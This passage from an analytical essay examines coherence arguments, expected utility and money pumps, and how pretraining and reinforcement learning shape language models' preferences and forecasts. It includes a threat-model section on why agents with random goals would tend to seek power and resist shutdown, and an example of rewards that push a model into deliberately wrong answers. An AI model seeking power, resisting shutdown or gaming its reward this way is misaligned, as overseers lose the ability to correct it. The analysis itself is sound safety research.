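If the robot instead treats every risk below 0.1% as zero, it avoids the cycle. But over a thousand trips with a risk of 0.09% each, the chance of at least one injury is 59%. A finite exchange rate between safety and parcels avoids both problems, which is a better practical argument for continuity than the penny case. An agent with more than one goal usually needs a rate for trading them off, even if lacking one would never expose it to a sure loss.

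### Two kinds of continuity

Preference continuity constrains an agent, while score continuity constrains the yardstick that grades the agent's credences. Neither implies the other.

The logarithmic score, for example, gives an infinite penalty to someone who has zero credence in a truth. It is continuous by the definition Pruss uses, which allows infinite scores. But a forecaster who wants the lowest expected penalty would accept a certain penalty of any finite size to avoid even the smallest chance of an infinite one. Her preferences among penalties therefore violate preference continuity.

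Conversely, Pruss's rule based on two circles jumps in the middle of the scale, but all its scores are finite. So a forecaster who maximizes her expected score under it satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including continuity.

Pruss could replace score continuity with a weaker condition. But preference continuity cannot be weakened in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, because any agent whose preferences can be represented by a single-number utility satisfies it.

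## What counts as the same outcome?

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky retells Omohundro's example of a driver who circles between three cities, replacing the driver with a taxi passenger. If she starts in San Francisco and each of the three rides costs $40, she ends up back there with $120 less. But a tourist who wanted to see the other two cities might take the same three taxis and be happy with her day. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes the same point about a trip to Paris. A traveler who buys a ticket there and a ticket back ends up at home with less money, but nobody has exploited her if she wanted to spend time in Paris.

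The taxi passenger has wasted her money only if being in San Francisco that evening is the same outcome as being there that morning. We can't tell from her three rides whether it is, but another offer might help. Suppose a bus will take her through both cities and back to San Francisco for $60. A tourist may well buy a ticket, while someone who cares only about where she ends up won't pay $60 to end up where she already is. Refusing the bus wouldn't settle the question, because she could still be a tourist who dislikes buses.

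### Any behavior maximizes something

Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent may care about when it has each fruit, in which case these trades only look like a cycle. Suppose it values having the banana at time 1, the carrot at time 2 and the apple at time 3 at five cents each, and places no value on any other fruit at those times. By trading, it gets 15 cents' worth of fruit for three cents, a gain of 12 cents. If it had kept the apple, it would have gained only five.

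The same trick works for any behavior. We can give utility 1 to the complete history of the world that occurs, including everything the agent does, and utility 0 to every other history. If chance is involved, we give utility 1 to each history that the agent's way of acting could produce.

Suppose a machine raises its left arm when a fair coin lands heads and its right arm when it lands tails. If heads followed by left and tails followed by right have utility 1, and the other two combinations have utility 0, the machine's behavior has an expected utility of 1. Always raising the same arm would have 0.5, and raising the opposite arm each time would have 0. If the machine instead raises an arm at random, assigning utility 1 to all four combinations still makes it a maximizer.

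This doesn't contradict the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which concerns preferences among gambles over outcomes but leaves open what the outcomes are. If the outcomes are pizza toppings, we can offer the same choices repeatedly and catch someone in a cycle, but if they are complete histories, no choice comes up twice.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this construction in 2018 to argue that coherence doesn't imply goal-directed behavior. In AI Impacts' summary, coherence excludes no behavior, so it can't exclude behavior that isn't goal-directed. Grace extends the argument, saying that coherence alone can't make an AI dangerous because a creature that only twitches on the ground can be perfectly coherent and threatens nobody.

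### Grace's reply to Shah

Some of Shah's critics accept the construction. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behavior. Grace also agrees that an agent could be coherent without being goal-directed, but objects that Shah's argument is about logical possibility. Even if coherence rules out no behavior, it may make some kinds of behavior much more likely than others.

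Grace's second objection is that an agent can look coherent without being coherent. Suppose an assistant bot agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the classes that were the reason for the upgrade. If the bot just likes talking to the gym's sales bot, it has done well by its own standards. But if it wants its user to have a good membership and plenty of money, and weighs these wishes differently at each step, it has a reason to change its preferences. That will change its behavior, even though an observer could have interpreted the old behavior as coherent.

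Grace compares this to two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying the stop. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. Both cars are standing still, but we expect the second to drive off once its passengers settle their argument.

When an agent resolves such a conflict, Grace expects the result to resemble what it started with. An agent that is inconsistent about whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen will probably settle on a figure such as twelve, rather than start to value one particular sequence of red and blue balls. It will usually look more goal-directed, since it no longer wastes effort on conflicting aims.

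Grace doesn't know how strong this pressure is, and notes that humans still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years. The pressure also doesn't apply to every odd preference. An AI that values red balls more on Tuesdays than on other days is coherent, so it has no internal reason to change. Its owner may have a reason to change it if she wouldn't pay $13 for a red ball and finds that the AI paid $15 because it was Tuesday, but that pressure comes from a conflict between her preferences and the AI's.

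Grace's reply is effective against the claim that coherence makes no difference to behavior. But the step from coherence to goal-directedness also assumes that AI systems with anything like preferences will start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks. If an AI cares mainly about its own conduct, pressure toward coherence will make its conduct more consistent.

### Saying what the agent cares about

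Yudkowsky usually says, or makes obvious, what the agent in each example cares about. Robert, the hospital administrator, values all lives equally and cares only about how many he saves, not about money. Yudkowsky then supposes that Robert instead values a 10-year-old's life at five times a 70-year-old's. We can no longer judge him by the total number of lives saved, so we have to count children and old people separately. If he values girls' lives more than boys', we have to divide the children too. Each time, we ask whether he could have spent the money differently and saved more people in one category without saving fewer in any other.

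The more categories there are, the easier it is to pass this test. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a woman starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She now has five apples and one orange, so she would have done better not to trade. But suppose her original apples were russets and the new ones are Bramleys. She has lost eight russets and gained five Bramleys, and we can't call that a loss without knowing how much she likes each variety. If every apple is its own category, trades that bring her a new apple can never be strictly worse than refusing to trade.

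Yudkowsky accepts this, remarking that "you can prefer some particular apples to other particular apples". He argues only that if an agent cares about certain things and wastes none of them, we can describe it as trading them at consistent rates. That answers the charge that he overlooked Shah's point. But to predict an AI's behavior from this argument, we need some other way to find out what the AI cares about.

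### Which differences may count?

Philosophers have discussed the same problem in human preferences. John Broome's example is Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go climbing in the Alps, because climbing frightens him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather climb than stay at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the Alps. His preferences form a cycle if staying at home is a single outcome, but not if staying at home after turning down the Alps is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. But anyone with circular preferences could distinguish outcomes in this way, and then transitivity wouldn't rule out any preferences.

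Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice passes this test if cowardice is a good reason to care which trip he turned down. The pizza customer seems to fail it, since there is no apparent reason to prefer a slice of mushroom pizza she gets after three swaps to the same slice without the swaps.

Allais's lottery is a harder case. Suppose again that nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, except that winning nothing after passing up a sure million has a utility of −10 because of bitter regret. The risky million is then worth 0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.99, slightly less than the sure million, which is worth 1. In the other choice there is no sure million to pass up, so the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.20 and the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.11. Allais's choices now fit expected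 utility, but on Broome's proposal we may describe the outcomes this way only if it is rational to care about the regret.

Yudkowsky makes a similar judgment about people who say they value the feeling of certainty. He allows that they may really value it, but he doesn't think a minute of comfort is a wise reason to give up a good chance of another $4 million.

These are judgments about what is worth wanting. Coherence arguments are attractive partly because they seem to avoid such judgments, as when Yudkowsky declines to say which pizza topping is best. Broome's proposal requires people to be indifferent between some outcomes, such as the two mushroom slices. Those who follow David Hume in thinking that no basic desire is irrational can't accept that requirement, and without it they have no grounds for calling any cycle irrational.

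To predict an AI's behavior, we only need to know which differences between outcomes affect its choices, not which ones it is rational to care about. That is an empirical question, though the evidence may be hard to interpret. For example, if a language model answers differently when someone rewords a question, an observer has to decide whether the two versions offered the same choice.

### What a prediction needs

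Bales points out that an observer can adjust the credences they attribute to an agent as well as the utilities. Suppose a chess robot lets its operator switch it off. It may not care about winning more games, or it may care only about winning but be certain that it can't block the switch. To make predictions, we need to limit which credences and utilities we can attribute to the agent. Bales suggests assuming that an advanced AI's credences roughly match the evidence. To narrow down its utilities, we could study systems built with current methods, or assume that its utility function is fairly simple.

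Requiring a utility function to be simple rules out most of those that the trick produces. Suppose an agent receives a yes-or-no signal before each of 100 actions. Across all 100 stages, there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ possible signal histories. A utility function that specifies an arbitrary action for each of these would be far too long for any computer to store. But some rules about conduct are very short. Grace mentions an agent that always takes the option labeled "A", and a preference for obeying instructions can also be described in a few words.

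To predict important behavior, such as an AI trying to acquire resources, we have to assume still more about the AI's goals. Bales's example is a utility function that adds 1 for every chess game won, wherever and whenever it takes place and however many the AI has already won. Bales acknowledges that this approach gives up the original hope of predicting a lot from very little. Once we know that much about an AI's goals, we may learn little more from the fact that it maximizes expected utility. Expected utility theory still helps with questions of degree, such as how small a chance of success would be enough for the chess robot to resist its operator.

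### Agents that care how they act

Suppose an AI assistant promises a courier $40 to deliver a parcel. An hour later, an equally good courier offers to do it for $30, and the assistant refuses. To an observer who counts only parcels and dollars, the assistant has accepted a sure loss of $10. It also looks inconsistent, because it would have chosen the cheaper courier if both offers had arrived together. But if the outcome includes whether the assistant keeps its word, the assistant got the outcome it preferred.

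Obedience can look even more wasteful. If an operator sends a delivery robot from the depot to the station, then to the harbor and then back to the depot, the robot runs down its battery and ends up where it began. An observer unaware of the instructions could mistake this for circular preferences. Someone could exploit the robot's obedience by impersonating the operator, but Bales notes that fraud also works on expected-utility maximizers.

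It also matters what exactly the agent values about its conduct. An agent that wants to keep as many promises as possible over its lifetime will break one today if that lets it keep five later, and it has a reason to avoid being switched off. An agent that simply refuses to break its current promise has no such reason. We can represent both as maximizing a utility function over histories.

### From expected utility to power

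Tarsney asks what else we have to assume to conclude that expected-utility maximizers will tend to seek power. In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a decision tree and assigns utilities only to the final outcomes. It ranks the positions it could reach without regard to its past choices, so it can't be like the assistant with the courier unless the outcomes record whether it kept its promise.

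Tarsney represents our ignorance of the agent's goals by choosing its utility function at random. The random choice must not favor any outcome over another or exclude any range of utility functions, and it must give zero probability to indifference between all outcomes. The agent's power is the range of gambles over outcomes that it can bring about.

Suppose an agent with random goals can take one position that lets it choose between outcomes A and B, or another that also offers C. If no two outcomes have equal utility, the agent likes C best with probability 1/3 and then takes the second position. Otherwise the two positions are equally good, and it picks one at random. It therefore takes the second position with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Tarsney proves that such an agent is always more likely than not to choose a position that offers everything another does and more. If the position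 extends the range of gambles in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Survival usually has this advantage over destruction, because a surviving agent could get roughly the same results as a destroyed one by doing nothing.

Often, though, neither position includes the other. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one to 25%, leaving the rest with about 8.3% each. An agent that likes every outcome except one does better in the first position, where it is sure to avoid the bad outcome. An agent that likes only one outcome does better in the second, where it has a 25% chance of getting it instead of 11%. Tarsney uses a case like this to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which one an agent with unknown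 goals will probably choose.

Prediction is easier when an agent can gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an expected-utility maximizer, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. But Tarsney notes that absolute power may be impossible if we distinguish outcomes finely enough. For example, an agent that has staged a coup can no longer bring about peace without a coup.

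The same difficulty affects the simpler result about survival. If outcomes record what the agent did, then resisting shutdown and then doing nothing is a different outcome from complying. Resisting no longer gives the agent every outcome that complying does, so the theorem doesn't apply. An agent with random goals may still be more likely to prefer resisting if it leads to more outcomes. Suppose complying leads to one outcome and resisting lets the agent choose between two others. If the agent ranks the three at random with no ties, its favorite is one of those two with probability 2/3.

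Tarsney also considers agents with an aversion to seeking power. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, an attraction to power is as likely as an aversion, so Tarsney thinks the agent might still be more likely than not to seek it. In the example, if every agent's attitude to resistance is strong enough to settle the choice, half of them resist instead of two thirds. But Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems are anything like random. If developers give nine agents in ten a decisive aversion to resisting shutdown, at most one in ten will resist, and all ten can still be expected-utility maximizers.

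## Does training give AI systems these properties?

Tarsney picks an agent's goals at random to represent our ignorance of them, but developers shape an AI's behavior through training, which repeatedly adjusts the model's numerical parameters to improve a score. We can check mathematically whether the score satisfies a structural assumption, but the trained model may not satisfy it even if the score does. The model may also behave differently across separate conversations than within a single one, where it can see its earlier answers.

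### Scoring the next word

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Given part of a text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Levine explains that training lowers the model's average surprise. The surprise for each token is −ln s, where s is the probability the model gave that token. This is the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper.

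Suppose 60% of the texts that begin in a certain way continue with "yes" and 40% with "no". A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 has an average surprise of 0.673. If it gives "yes" 0.7 instead, the average rises to 0.696. The difference of 0.023 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the true frequencies and is zero only when they match.

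These probabilities also add up to 1 by construction, because the network's final step rescales its raw outputs. But they measure how likely a piece of text is to appear, which can differ from how likely it is to be true. If most people who answer a certain trivia question online get it wrong, the best predictor gives the wrong answer a high probability, even if it could work out the right answer from other texts.

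A language model can give "yes" a probability of 0.6 after both "Is A true?" and "Is A false?" without violating the axioms of probability. The two probabilities concern different texts, and one writer's answer to the first question doesn't logically settle another writer's answer to the second. If the numbers were credences in A and not-A, they would be incoherent because they add up to more than 1.

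A forecast that a model writes out, such as "60%", is a piece of text. The probabilities of the model writing "50%", "60%" and every other possible answer add up to 1, but the architecture doesn't force the figures it writes for A and not-A to add up to 100%. If people publish incoherent forecasts, a perfect predictor of their writing will reproduce the incoherence.

### Must a next-word predictor be exploitable?

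The philosopher Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that no amount of training can fix this. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and a model gives these probabilities:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is A true? | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Is B true? | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Is A or B true? | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The probabilities are consistent, since 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. But a model that always outputs the most likely word (greedy selection) will give the contradictory answers "no", "no" and "yes".

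Some philosophers think it rational to assert one's best guess on each question even when the guesses conflict, so Goldstein moves on to bets. Suppose the model divides its probability among three hypotheses about how likely A and B are:

| Hypothesis | Model's probability | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

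The most likely figure is 30% for A and 40% for B. For "A or B" it is also 30%, because the second and third hypotheses, with a combined probability of 0.6, both give that figure. If the model trades bets that pay $100 at these prices, it buys the bet on A for $30 and the bet on B for $40, and sells the bet on "A or B" for $30. It owes on the third bet whatever it wins on the first two, so it always loses $40. A person with the same uncertainty would average the hypotheses, weighted by probability, and get 21%, 25% and 46%, which are coherent.

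Preferences can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the model gives probability 0.4 to the ranking A > B > C and 0.2 each to B > C > A, C > A > B and C > B > A. Its most likely answers are then A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 0.6.

Chatbots usually sample their words at random according to the probabilities, which Goldstein thinks makes matters worse. Suppose a model picks tea over coffee nine times out of ten and will pay a penny for whichever it picks. A trader can give it tea for its coffee and a penny, then keep offering coffee for the tea and another penny in new conversations until it accepts, which takes ten attempts on average.

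The argument makes two assumptions about the model's probabilities. The first is semantic coherence, meaning that the probabilities of answers reflect an underlying set of probabilities for propositions. Without it, the model could answer no to all three questions in the first table. Goldstein defends this assumption by arguing that people's writing is mostly consistent, so a model that lacked semantic coherence would predict text less well. The second assumption is that the model stays uncertain, as in the betting example, where no hypothesis has a probability of one half or more. Goldstein argues that varied training text and a penalty on extreme predictions keep models uncertain.

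Goldstein also makes an exception for questions within a single conversation. After a powerful enough model has put A at 30% and B at 40% in the same conversation, it may predict with certainty that the next figure should be 70%. Goldstein therefore distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of the context, which exists only for one conversation, and compares the agent of the context to a resolute chooser.

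This exception matters for money pumps too. The pumps for completeness and Independence work only on agents that ignore their earlier choices. A language model without stored memory has to ignore them when each offer comes in a new conversation. Decision-Tree Separability is disputed as a requirement of rationality, but it describes the model well in that case. Within a conversation, the same model could follow Thornley's policy or keep to a plan.

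Some evidence supports the exception. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b for the probabilities of 14 related events about a stock's next-day return. Its forecasts were incoherent when each question had its own session, but almost perfectly coherent when a single query covered all 14.

Goldstein suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources from a rogue AI, and that short conversations may be safer because they keep models exploitable. This defense would be fragile because an AI that kept a record of its trades and consulted it in each new conversation could avoid being exploited this way.

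### What expected reward ranks

After pretraining, developers usually train models by reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer or takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. Its rule for choosing outputs is its policy. *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, a paper on training models to give several answers, states the standard objective, which is to maximize expected reward. For a single prompt, this is:

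J(π) = Σ π(y) × R(y)

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy π produces output y, and R(y) is the reward for it. Because each probability is simply multiplied by a fixed number, expected reward is linear in the probabilities:

J(pA + (1−p)C) = p × J(A) + (1−p) × J(C)

If A has a higher expected reward than B, mixing both with C in the same proportion shrinks the gap but can't reverse it. The expected-reward objective therefore satisfies Independence, so no choice of rewards would produce Allais's pattern. With finite rewards, the objective also satisfies the other three axioms.

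The trained policy can still violate Independence, because the objective ranks policies and the model is only one of them. Two policies that differ only in situations that never come up in training have the same expected training reward, so if no training episode resembles Allais's lottery, the reward doesn't favor one pattern of choices over another. Training may also settle on a suboptimal policy, and Rawat (2026) warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that this can happen without any sign that something is wrong.

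Even a policy that is optimal for its reward can lack a property that the objective has. DReST, the reward that Thornley's team used to train agents to have preferential gaps, is a number, so its expected value ranks every pair of policies. But the highest-ranked policies choose at random between short and long runs, as an agent with a preferential gap would.

### The pull of a reference model

Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually an earlier version of the model they are training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the reference model already writes fluently and follows instructions, and the penalty helps preserve this. The objective becomes:

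expected reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

The second term is the KL divergence of the new policy π from the reference policy π₀, multiplied by a penalty weight β. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(R/β), where R is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

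Suppose there are two possible answers with rewards of 1 and 0, the reference model picks each half the time, and β is 1. The best policy then picks the better answer with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73%.

| Policy | Expected reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the better answer | 1 | 0.693 | 0.307 |
| The better answer 73% of the time | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
| Each answer half the time | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
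| Always the worse answer | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 |

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that the mixture of the two options does better than every other policy, including either pure choice. This violates Independence, under which a mixture of two options can't be better than both.

Expected utility theory requires utilities that stay fixed while the probabilities vary, so we can't avoid the violation by redescribing the outcomes so that an answer's value depends on how probable the policy made it. Under the 73% policy, both redescribed answers are worth 0.620 after the penalty, but these values change whenever the policy does.

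The penalty can also violate preference continuity. If the reference model gave some answer a probability of exactly zero, any chance of producing that answer would incur an infinite penalty, which no finite reward could offset. In practice, language models usually give every token some probability, though a whole answer may still be extremely unlikely.

An observer could easily misread this kind of policy. If the reference model picks the better answer only 1% of the time, the best policy with β at 1 picks it about 2.7% of the time. The model will nearly always give the lower-reward answer, even though training has worked perfectly.

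### Goldstein's argument after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes what a model's probability distribution over words represents, though Goldstein treats it as irrelevant because the model still chooses words from such a distribution. After pretraining, a probability of 0.9 for "yes" predicts how a text will continue, whereas after reinforcement learning it reflects how much reward "yes" led to during training.

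If the reference model favors neither option, a policy that is optimal under the penalty can't have the cycle in Goldstein's example. The policy is more likely to pick the option with the higher reward, so a cycle in its most likely choices would require A to have a higher reward than B, B than C, and C than A, which is impossible. For example, if A, B and C have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 and β is 1, the policy picks A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Goldstein mentions random choice of this form in a footnote as a possible model of language models but doesn't pursue it.

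The cycle can return if the reference model is biased. Suppose it is ten times as likely to pick the first option listed as the second, and a trader asks about "A or B", "B or C" and "C or A". With the same rewards, the trained policy favors the first option in all three questions, even picking C over A 58% of the time.

Reinforcement learning also weakens the assumption that models stay uncertain. In the example with two answers, lowering the penalty weight β from 1 to 0.1 raises the probability of the better answer from 73% to 99.995%. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward a single outcome, which the penalty only opposes, to the expected-reward objective itself. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model that can't represent the ideal policy exactly may collapse toward fewer and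 fewer correct answers as β shrinks.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to contradict this. It proves that with the penalty, the best policy gives some probability to every action the reference model might take. But that probability may be tiny, and the theorem describes the best policy rather than the one training finds.

A model can give nearly the same answers every time and still be incoherent. When Andrews and Sarkar repeated their questions five times, 95% of gpt-oss-120b's answers were identical all five times, and averaging the repeats made the forecasts only slightly more coherent. Goldstein is therefore right that this model is exploitable across sessions, but because its answers varied so little, uncertainty between hypotheses is unlikely to be the main reason.

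Like Goldstein's person, a model that reasons in writing before it answers could average the three hypotheses, arrive at 21%, and then be certain of writing "21%". Goldstein considers models that reach such certainty from earlier uncertainty, but argues that pretraining discourages this. A reward for accurate forecasts would encourage it. The claim that language models can never be coherent is therefore too strong, though nothing in their design guarantees coherence.

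### Paying for honest confidence

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If the model also states how confident it is, that statement doesn't affect the reward, so the model has no incentive to state its confidence honestly. This reward also encourages guessing, because a guess with a 20% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.2, while admitting ignorance receives 0.

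Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier penalty from the reward. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, the expected reward is:

p − p(1 − p) = p²

An answer with a 60% chance of being right therefore earns 0.36, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09. The model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

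The Brier penalty doesn't work as a reward on its own. A model that honestly reports a 60% chance of being right expects a penalty of 0.24, but it can reduce the penalty to zero by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. Doubling the penalty while keeping the reward for correctness causes a milder version of this problem. An honest model with probability p of being right then expects a reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half, so it does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns zero.

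Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, work out which rewards avoid this. For a proper score, the condition is that a right answer never earns less than a wrong one stated with the same confidence. The doubled penalty fails this condition at low confidence. For example, at a stated confidence of zero, a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0.

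They also trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, with different rewards. The table shows its accuracy, in percent, on questions with some of the source material randomly removed. Questions are harder when the missing material is relevant.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
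| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Doubling the penalty cut accuracy by more than half on the hard questions but by only about a sixth on the easy ones, as we would expect if the model gives up when its chances are poor. But the same incentive can produce very different policies. On one set of math problems the doubled penalty made almost no difference, and on another it reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

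Tan and colleagues also show that we can build these rewards from a quiz. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, and declining to answer earns 0. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering is worthwhile only for someone at least 75% sure. Suppose the threshold t varies, and the model answers whenever its stated confidence c is above t. If we give each threshold a weight of 2(1 − t) and add up the results, a right answer earns 2c − c² and a wrong one −c², which is exactly the reward Damani and colleagues used. Levinstein's practical defense of proper scores averages over possible decisions in the same way, but in training a developer chooses the decisions.

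In experiments by Damani and colleagues, training with the combined reward gave nearly the same accuracy as training with the ordinary reward (62.1% against 63.0%) on questions like those used in training. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.03 with the combined reward and 0.37 with the ordinary reward. On six other datasets, the gap was 0.21 with the combined reward, 0.46 with the ordinary reward and 0.40 before either kind of training.

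This reward scores one answer at a time. If a model gives different answers to a question on different attempts, and only one can be right, its confidences in them should add up to no more than 1. Damani and colleagues found that these sums were close to 1 on familiar questions but often exceeded 1 on unfamiliar ones, though by less than after ordinary training. A proper score for each answer therefore makes a model's answers more coherent with one another, but only indirectly, by making each confidence more accurate.

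Andrews and Sarkar propose training models directly to minimize the profit that a bookmaker could guarantee by betting against a whole set of their forecasts. Developers wouldn't need to know how the events turned out. But as Andrews and Sarkar note, someone who is certain of a single absurd outcome is perfectly coherent, so training would also have to reward accuracy.

### Is it worth becoming unexploitable?

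Even if coherence isn't part of the reward, other pressures might favor it. Bales expects people to put a lot of work into making AI systems capable, the most capable systems to survive commercial selection, and AI itself to help train its successors. These pressures should make AI less exploitable. But Bales doubts that they will make it fully immune to exploitation, because the benefits are limited and there are real drawbacks.

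Immunity to exploitation helps an AI only if someone would otherwise exploit it. If an AI has circular preferences about a rare mineral, a trader can profit only by discovering the cycle and obtaining some of the mineral. Developers could spend the effort of removing the cycle on something else, such as teaching the AI to understand financial markets. An agent that distinguishes many possible states would also need too much computation to choose exactly as an expected-utility maximizer does. It can reduce the computation by distinguishing fewer states, but then it loses detail that might matter.

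Bales also points to institutions that do well despite being exploitable in principle. Suppose a company's board has three members. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Majority voting then gives the board circular preferences, yet many companies in fiercely competitive markets use it. This suggests that circular preferences needn't do much harm. But boards remember their past decisions and can refuse to reopen them, a protection that a language model lacks if it starts afresh in every conversation.

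Such a model also runs in many copies at once, so a trader who finds a cycle in one copy's preferences can exploit it in all of them. A trick that gains one cent per conversation would gain $100,000 over ten million conversations. This strengthens Levine's argument that competition selects against agents that trade in circles, since a company losing that much would have a good reason to act. However, the company might just limit what the model can spend or give it a record of past trades, and neither change would make the model's preferences coherent.

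Training exerts little pressure against rare losses. If an agent's cyclic preferences let a trader take three cents from it in one training episode out of a thousand, removing the cycle would gain only 0.003 cents per episode on average, and many other improvements would gain more. This fits Bales's weaker prediction that AI will come closer to expected-utility maximization mainly in situations it often encounters, and especially where exploitation is a serious risk.

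### Would an incoherent agent repair itself?

Omohundro expected machines to find and remove their own weaknesses. Bales isn't sure that AI systems will modify themselves this way, and it is also unclear whether an incoherent agent would see anything to repair. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It sells an apple for $1 and buys it back for $2. It considered both trades fair, so on that basis it has no reason to object to the result. But it now has the same apple and a dollar less, and it prefers more money to less.

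The direct comparison gives the agent a reason to change something, but its preferences don't determine what to change. It could price apples at $1, $2 or anything in between. It could also keep both prices and refuse to buy back an apple for more than it received.

The pizza customer has a similar choice, and each option has a drawback by her present standards. If she reverses her preference for mushroom over onion, the cycle disappears, but she will later pay a penny to swap mushroom for onion, which she now considers worse. If she instead keeps her preferences and stops after the first swap, she must turn down a slice she prefers to the one she holds. Both options stop the waiter from taking all her money, but only the first gives her preferences that a utility function can represent.

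## Are the forecasts and choices of language models coherent?

Training may or may not make a language model's answers coherent, so we have to test models to find out. Forecasts are the simplest case to test, because the probabilities of related events must follow known rules.

### Betting against forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models a stock's returns over the previous 60 days and asked about its return on the next day. They divided the possible returns into four ranges: a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise. There are 14 ways to pick some but not all of these ranges, such as "any rise" or "anything except a large fall". Each model gave a probability for each of the 14, answering each question in a separate session. The researchers collected 365,100 answers across 100 combinations of stock and date and many variations on the basic test.

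They measured incoherence by the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee, per dollar staked, by betting at the model's probabilities. In one case, a model gave a stock a 0.4000 probability of a small fall, 0.3833 of a small rise, and 0.8167 of one or the other. The first two add up to 0.7833, so the third is 0.0334 too high to match them. The bookmaker buys bets on the small fall and the small rise from the model and sells it a bet on either happening. Each bet pays a third of a dollar if it wins. Whatever the bookmaker wins on the first two bets he owes on the third, so he keeps the difference in price, 0.0334/3 dollars or about 1.1 cents, whatever the stock does.

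The same number measures how far the forecasts are from being coherent. If we raise the two separate probabilities by 0.011 each and lower the combined one by 0.011, the separate probabilities sum to the combined one.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. On average, making Mistral's 14 forecasts coherent would require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. For gpt-oss-120b, a change of 0.2 points would be enough, which is still about 40 times more than could be due to rounding. gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025, was more coherent than much newer models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. Andrews and Sarkar used each provider's default reasoning settings, so the ranking may partly reflect how much each model reasoned before it answered.

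More coherent models also tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation between coherence and accuracy was 0.91, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order. But the models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence, with average Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, presumably because nobody can predict the next day's return very well.

In further tests on gpt-oss-120b alone, Andrews and Sarkar added to each question a short note that should not have changed the answer. Most of the notes made the forecasts less coherent, in the worst cases by about a factor of ten. Even a note that the user had drunk coffee that morning had an effect. Incoherence increased most with a note in which the user expressed optimism and one in which the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of "around 70%".

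A number like that could cause incoherence. Suppose a model would otherwise give an event a probability of 0.40 and its opposite 0.60, and the note moves each forecast a tenth of the way toward 0.70. The forecasts become 0.43 and 0.61, which add up to 1.04 rather than 1.

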